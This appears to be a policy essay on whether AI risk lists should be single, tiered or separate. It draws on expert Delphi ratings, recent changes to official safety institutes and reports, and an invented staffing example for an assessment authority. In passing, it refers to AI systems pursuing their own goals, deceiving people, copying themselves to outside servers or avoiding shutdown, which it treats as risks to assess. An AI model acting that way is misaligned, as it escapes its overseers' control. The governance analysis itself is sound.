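|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks | Covered | Covered |
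| Unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs | Covered | Covered |
| Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental impact | Covered | Outside the scope |
| Market concentration, unequal access to AI research | Own sections | No sections of their own |
| Human autonomy | No section of its own | Own section |

Loss of control has about eight of the 51 pages on individual risks in 2026, more than any other risk, judging by the page numbers in the table of contents. Biological and chemical risks have about seven. An equal split among the eight risks would give each just over six.

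The new scope still includes harms short of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues cover scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, and they note that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm. Bias is also documented, so a lack of evidence can't explain why they left it out. They seem to have asked whether a harm comes from new capabilities, which is close to the test the EU Code's drafters applied to discrimination.

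There is no direct evidence that this was another retreat under political pressure, although staff from the renamed UK institute work in the report's secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, who chairs the report, attributes the change to extensive consultation. He thinks rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The narrower report is also meant to complement the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which considers the wider concerns.

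This gives critics of combined lists some support, because an expert group that had tried a broad list chose a narrower one. The choice doesn't establish that the broad edition had neglected catastrophic risks. If the UN panel covers bias and privacy well, those subjects will have moved to another official report; otherwise they will get less official attention than before.

### Did bundling put catastrophic risks in danger?

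In 2024, Albergotti and an attendee at the NAIAC meeting warned that work against bioweapons could be dismissed as "woke AI" if it was listed with more divisive causes. Trump later used the label in the title of an official order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on the day of the Action Plan. But the order set rules for the language models that federal agencies buy and did not apply to work against bioweapons.

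| Instrument | Outcome | Catastrophic risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Lost whole | Lost the reporting duty | Lost the civil-rights provisions |
| NIST's framework | Revision under way | Sentence still online in August 2026 | Diversity references due for removal |
| US institute | Renamed and refocused | Kept weapons and cyberattacks, with loss of control unnamed | Privacy and workforce skills unnamed |
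| UK institute | Renamed and refocused | Kept weapons and cyberattacks | Dropped bias, kept fraud and child abuse |
| International AI Safety Report | Narrowed after consultation | Kept | Dropped bias and privacy, kept scams and intimate images |

Only one of the five was lost entirely. In the others, the people in charge were able to remove or play down disputed subjects and keep the work on weapons. Bias and diversity fared worse than bioweapons, so the warning was more accurate about the attack than about which subjects it would harm.

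However, the order was also the only one of the five that placed a binding duty on developers, so someone who cares more about legal force than about how many documents survived could reasonably think the warning was half right. The Republicans' other objection, that the order held back innovation, complicates this view. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 although it contained nothing on bias, so a narrow scope doesn't guarantee that a duty on powerful developers will survive.

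Five prominent cases can't settle the matter. They leave out any proposals that officials dropped early for fear of the label, where bundling may have done more harm. The cases also span only a few years, and another government could be less careful about what it removes.

Weapons risks may have lasted because they already had defenders. Military and intelligence officials worried about biological and chemical attacks long before these appeared on any AI list, and a government that dislikes the word "safety" can continue the work by calling it security. Loss of control has fewer such defenders. It is firmly established in the EU Code and in SB 53, but it was not named in the US institute's new focus.

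## Choosing between one list, a tiered list and separate lists

Drafters can decide whether bias, weapons and loss of control share a duty, a budget and a staff, though they can't control which risks the next government will defend. They can write one list with the same duty for every entry, a tiered list, or separate lists in different instruments.

A single list is the easiest to agree on, because nobody has to accept a lower rank for the risk they care about. Its breadth also helps with harms nobody foresaw, as when the European Commission used the Digital Services Act's general wording to open the Grok case. But a single list leaves the priorities to whoever carries it out, and if the risks compete for the same staff, the multitask model predicts that effort will go to the better-rewarded ones. When this design fails, the neglected risk usually stays in the document and gets much the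 same paragraph every year, but nobody tests for it.

A tiered list can impose a strong duty for a few risks without dropping the others. But people will argue over which risks belong in the top tier, as they did over discrimination in the EU Code. If companies decide for themselves whether a lower-tier risk applies to them, that tier may become optional in practice. A likely sign of this is that no company ever finds that a lower-tier risk applies. A tiered list can also fail if the top tier includes nearly everything, which is why GovAI's researchers wanted to label only some actions as core.

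With separate lists, each law can be specific and each authority can hire its own experts. But two laws have to pass, and in the United States in 2024 neither list became binding. Even if both pass, some harms may fit neither. A cyberattack that shuts down one hospital could be too small for a law on catastrophes and outside a law on discrimination and privacy. The gap becomes apparent when each authority refers the case to the other.

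Seven choices help a drafter pick a design: the list's purpose, the criterion for including a risk, who owns each risk, the budget, the thresholds for action, the reporting, and the rule for changing the list. This order makes sense because the earlier choices limit the later ones.

### What the list is for

One list is enough if it is only meant to inform people, and the drafter can skip the questions about budgets and thresholds. If the list is meant to make a company or an authority act, the drafter needs to know whether the list's supporters want the same action.

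People worried about near-term AI risks and people worried about long-term ones may not have to support a measure for the same reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that they cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which both groups support a measure and leave their deeper disagreement unsettled. For example, both might support a rule that gives independent evaluators access to a model before release, one group because it wants tests for racial bias and the other because it wants to know whether the model resists being shut down. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

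Stix and Maas set two conditions. The disagreement has to be hard to resolve in the time available, and the groups must share an urgent practical problem. Both seem to hold for AI risk lists, although they admit that others may dispute the urgency or think the disagreement can be resolved.

They also warn that such agreements are stopgaps that can break down unexpectedly, and that a sloppy one may produce vague principles instead of a policy. Risk lists are especially prone to vagueness, since two groups can sign a document that names bias and bioweapons without agreeing on any test for either.

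Agreeing on a list also doesn't settle which work takes priority when resources run short. If the evaluators have time for only one set of tests, the two groups that supported access will want different ones. A drafter can discover such disagreements early by asking supporters which work should stop first if the budget is halved. If they can't agree, the list needs protected budgets or a named person to decide.

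### What a risk needs to get on the list

An entry criterion based only on evidence favours harms that have already happened, and it helped keep loss of control out of NIST's 2024 profile. A criterion based only on severity excludes too little, because experts can imagine a severe version of almost any AI risk.

The best illustration is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing other people's answers and reasons. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study's 24 risks came from a taxonomy that combines 74 earlier frameworks.

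Each expert rated the severity of risks only in areas where they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale intangible damage, such as a total surveillance state.

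On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organizations took no additional measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, calls this the outlook "under current trajectories". The experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic" (realistic and cost-effective) measures.

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
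|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination | Outside the top five | More than 5% | 5–10% |

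Loss of control has no category of its own. The closest category is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, but systems that can copy themselves are listed under dangerous capabilities, along with systems that can deceive people or help design weapons.

### Whether the ratings support a broad list

A defender of broad lists could argue that any risk with a 10% chance of catastrophe belongs on an official list, which would admit 18 of the 24. That is a fair argument for naming those risks, but the threshold is much less useful for dividing staff among them, because it doesn't rank the 18 that meet it.

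The severity scores don't rank them well either, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. This is partly because each score is an average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from the research group behind the study, multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. A risk certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) therefore scores 3, as does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophe (level 5), though few authorities would treat the two alike.

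The chance of catastrophe is more informative than the severity score. Dangerous capabilities and false information have nearly the same severity score, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. The 95% confidence intervals still overlap slightly (16.9% to 26.4% and 8.9% to 18.1%).

The definition of catastrophe also makes the ratings of different risks more similar. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds were possible. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic because of deaths, financial losses, lost privacy or another harm. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI decisions much below $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, about the financial threshold for catastrophe. Another expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm,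 a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe. The two may have had quite different harms in mind.

The risks separated more clearly when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick up to three of the 24 that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have had 12.5%. Discrimination was again outside the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity, so the ranking depends quite heavily on how researchers ask.

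Turning these percentages directly into tiers would be a mistake. If a drafter reserved the top tier for risks that stay above 10% after pragmatic measures, it would include environmental harm, at 12%, but exclude AI pursuing its own goals, at 9%. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a reference level for comparison and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

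There are other reasons for caution:

- The experts were specialists in AI risk without a track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.
- People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and then rate their own field, may be unusually worried about it.
- Different groups rated different risks, so part of the gap between two risks could be a gap between two groups.
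- About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America.
- Nobody rated how well any particular measure would work, and an authority may do more good on a moderate risk it can fix than on a severe one it can't.

Forecasters in tournaments have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths for a catastrophe.

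Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong, because they aren't independent. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate this combined chance.

The study is decent evidence that experts worry about many AI risks, but fairly weak evidence about how those risks rank. A sensible entry criterion would accept either documented harm or a plausible route to severe harm that researchers have started to test. Requiring both would exclude most catastrophic risks until it was too late. Severity can then help decide each risk's tier. A drafter who wants a panel's advice on tiers should ask every member to divide a fixed number of staff among all the entries, because the authority will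 have to make the same decision.

### Owners, budgets and thresholds

Each entry on a list needs a named owner. Saeri and colleagues found that experts held AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for nearly all risks, but they warn that when many share responsibility, nobody may take it. Badly drawn categories make this worse. Their taxonomy gives child sexual abuse material as an example of toxic content, but puts humiliating sexual imagery under fraud and scams. An authority that copied those categories could have two teams responsible for the same image generator, each expecting the other to deal with it.

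Risks should share a budget if the work on them overlaps. Bias and CBRN risks mostly need different experts, so work on each is better protected by its own minimum budget. A drafter who can't get a minimum for a catastrophic risk has more reason to consider a separate law.

The thresholds for action will probably have to differ as well. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI with older industries that limit the probability of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help with a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues think these are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because testing what a model can do may not reveal the harm. For bias, a limit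 on the gap in error rates between groups would work better.

A moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If each developer only has to show that its model is hardly more dangerous than a competitor's latest one, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. An authority can avoid this by fixing the baseline to a particular date and changing it only with a published explanation.

### Reporting and changing the list

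An authority should report on each risk separately, because the total number of completed assessments can rise while work on one risk stops. Refineries now track process safety apart from injuries for the same reason.

An authority that adds a risk to a list should have to say who will work on it and, if there is no new money, what those people will stop doing. If it removes one, it should have to publish its reason and name the law that will cover the risk instead. Exclusions should also expire, so that an authority that leaves out a risk because the evidence is thin has to reconsider it within a year.

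The authority should decide when a risk changes tier. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may try to exploit definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden.

One list is usually enough if it is only meant to inform, or if the same people can do the work for all the risks. A tiered list tends to suit an authority that has to enforce duties covering very different risks with a fixed staff. Separate lists usually make sense if a second law has a good chance of passing and would bring its own staff.

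### An authority with 20 assessors

Suppose an authority must assess AI for bias, abusive imagery, CBRN and loss of control, and has 20 assessors who each work ten months a year. Eight developers have models powerful enough to need a yearly assessment for both CBRN and loss of control. Thousands of products could be biased or produce abusive images, so the authority can only check a sample. All these numbers are invented.

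Under one list, staff work on the risks that draw complaints, which are nearly all about images and bias. Under a tiered list, the authority reserves four assessors each for CBRN and loss of control, because eight assessments at five months each take 40 months of work. It reserves three each for bias and abusive imagery. The remaining six move to wherever they are needed, and in a quiet year they split their time evenly between bias and imagery.

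Under separate lists, two authorities share the same 20 posts. The second authority needs its own managers, lawyers and secure computers, which take up four posts and leave 16 for assessors.

| Risk | Months per assessment | One list | Tiered list | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4 | 8 staff, 20 assessments | 6 staff, 15 assessments | 4 staff, 10 assessments |
| Abusive imagery | 2 | 9 staff, 45 assessments | 6 staff, 30 assessments | 4 staff, 20 assessments |
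| CBRN | 5 | 2 staff, 4 assessments | 4 staff, 8 assessments | 4 staff, 8 assessments |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 assessor, 2 assessments | 4 staff, 8 assessments | 4 staff, 8 assessments |
| Total | | 20 staff, 71 assessments | 20 staff, 61 assessments | 16 staff, 46 assessments |

One list produces the most assessments, so a director who had to justify the budget with a single number would prefer it. But under one list, the authority checks only two of the eight developers for loss of control. Under the tiered list, it checks all eight and does five fewer assessments on bias and fifteen fewer on imagery. People harmed by products that go unchecked as a result have a real complaint, and the authority should publish the trade-off.

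Separate lists do worse than the tiered list here only because the number of posts is fixed at 20. If the second law came with four new posts, both designs would have the same number of assessors, and with more than four, separate lists would have more. A drafter should therefore ask how much new money a separate law would bring before rejecting it.

The reserve needs an escalation rule, or whoever complains loudest will get it. The authority could move all six floating assessors to one risk, for up to four months, when any of these happens:

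- **Bias:** an error-rate gap goes over the limit in a product that affects more than 100,000 people.
- **Abusive imagery:** monthly reports about one service reach three times their usual level.
- **CBRN:** a test shows that a model gives more help than the authority's limit allows.
- **Loss of control:** a developer reports that a system copied itself to an outside server or avoided being shut down.

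The reserved assessors stay where they are. If two emergencies happen at once, the director sends the reserve to the one whose harm would be harder to undo, and publishes the decision. The choice will sometimes be contentious, since abusive images are also almost impossible to recall once they have spread.

A drafter can test such a plan with a method that Ziosi and colleagues describe, robust decision making, which compares options across many possible futures instead of one forecast. Three futures are enough to show the idea for the tiered list:

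| Year | Bias | Abusive imagery | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 15 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| Four-month imagery scandal | 12 | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| Four-month loss-of-control incident | 12 | 24 | 8 | 8, plus the investigation |

The plan works reasonably well because no emergency reduces the number of CBRN or loss-of-control assessments. Under one list, a director facing the same imagery scandal could borrow all three people who work on those two risks for four months. They would then finish two CBRN assessments instead of four and one loss-of-control assessment instead of two.

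The example assumes that a floating assessor is useful wherever the director sends them, but specialists aren't interchangeable. For the reserve, the authority should hire people who can do general work, such as checking test records and interviewing developers, and let the specialists lead. It should also recalculate the minimums every year. If the number of powerful developers rose from eight to ten, CBRN and loss of control would each need five assessors.

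### Warning signs after a year

After a year, the authority will have enough records to see whether the design is working. Four indicators are easy to collect, though each may have an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments completed for each risk | Three on loss of control, when the plan was eight | One difficult case took most of the year | Hours worked on each risk |
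| Findings that changed a release | None for a whole risk | The models were safe enough | Repeat a few assessments with an outside team |
| Unspent minimum shares | Two of the four CBRN posts are empty | Specialists are hard to recruit | Pay, and whether outside experts could do the work |
| Identical text across reports | The same findings for different models | Standard descriptions of methods | Test results and conclusions only |

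A change to a release could be a delay, a new safeguard or a restriction on who can use the model. For rare risks, a year without any such change is hard to interpret. If one model in ten had a serious CBRN flaw and the assessors always caught it, eight independent assessments in a year would find nothing 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Over two years, the chance of finding nothing would fall to about 19%, so a second year without a change is a better reason to call in an outside team.

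A risk's minimum share can go to other work even when every post is filled. In a busy month, the loss-of-control team may answer complaints about images but still record the hours as loss-of-control work. The authority should therefore compare timesheets with the work produced. Unspent money should stay with its risk for another year, because returning it to the general budget would give managers a reason to leave posts empty.

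The easiest way to find identical text is with software that compares each report with last year's and with other companies' reports, and compares its chapters on different risks with each other. If a company's CBRN and loss-of-control chapters reach the same conclusion in the same words, the assessor should ask for the underlying test results before accepting either.
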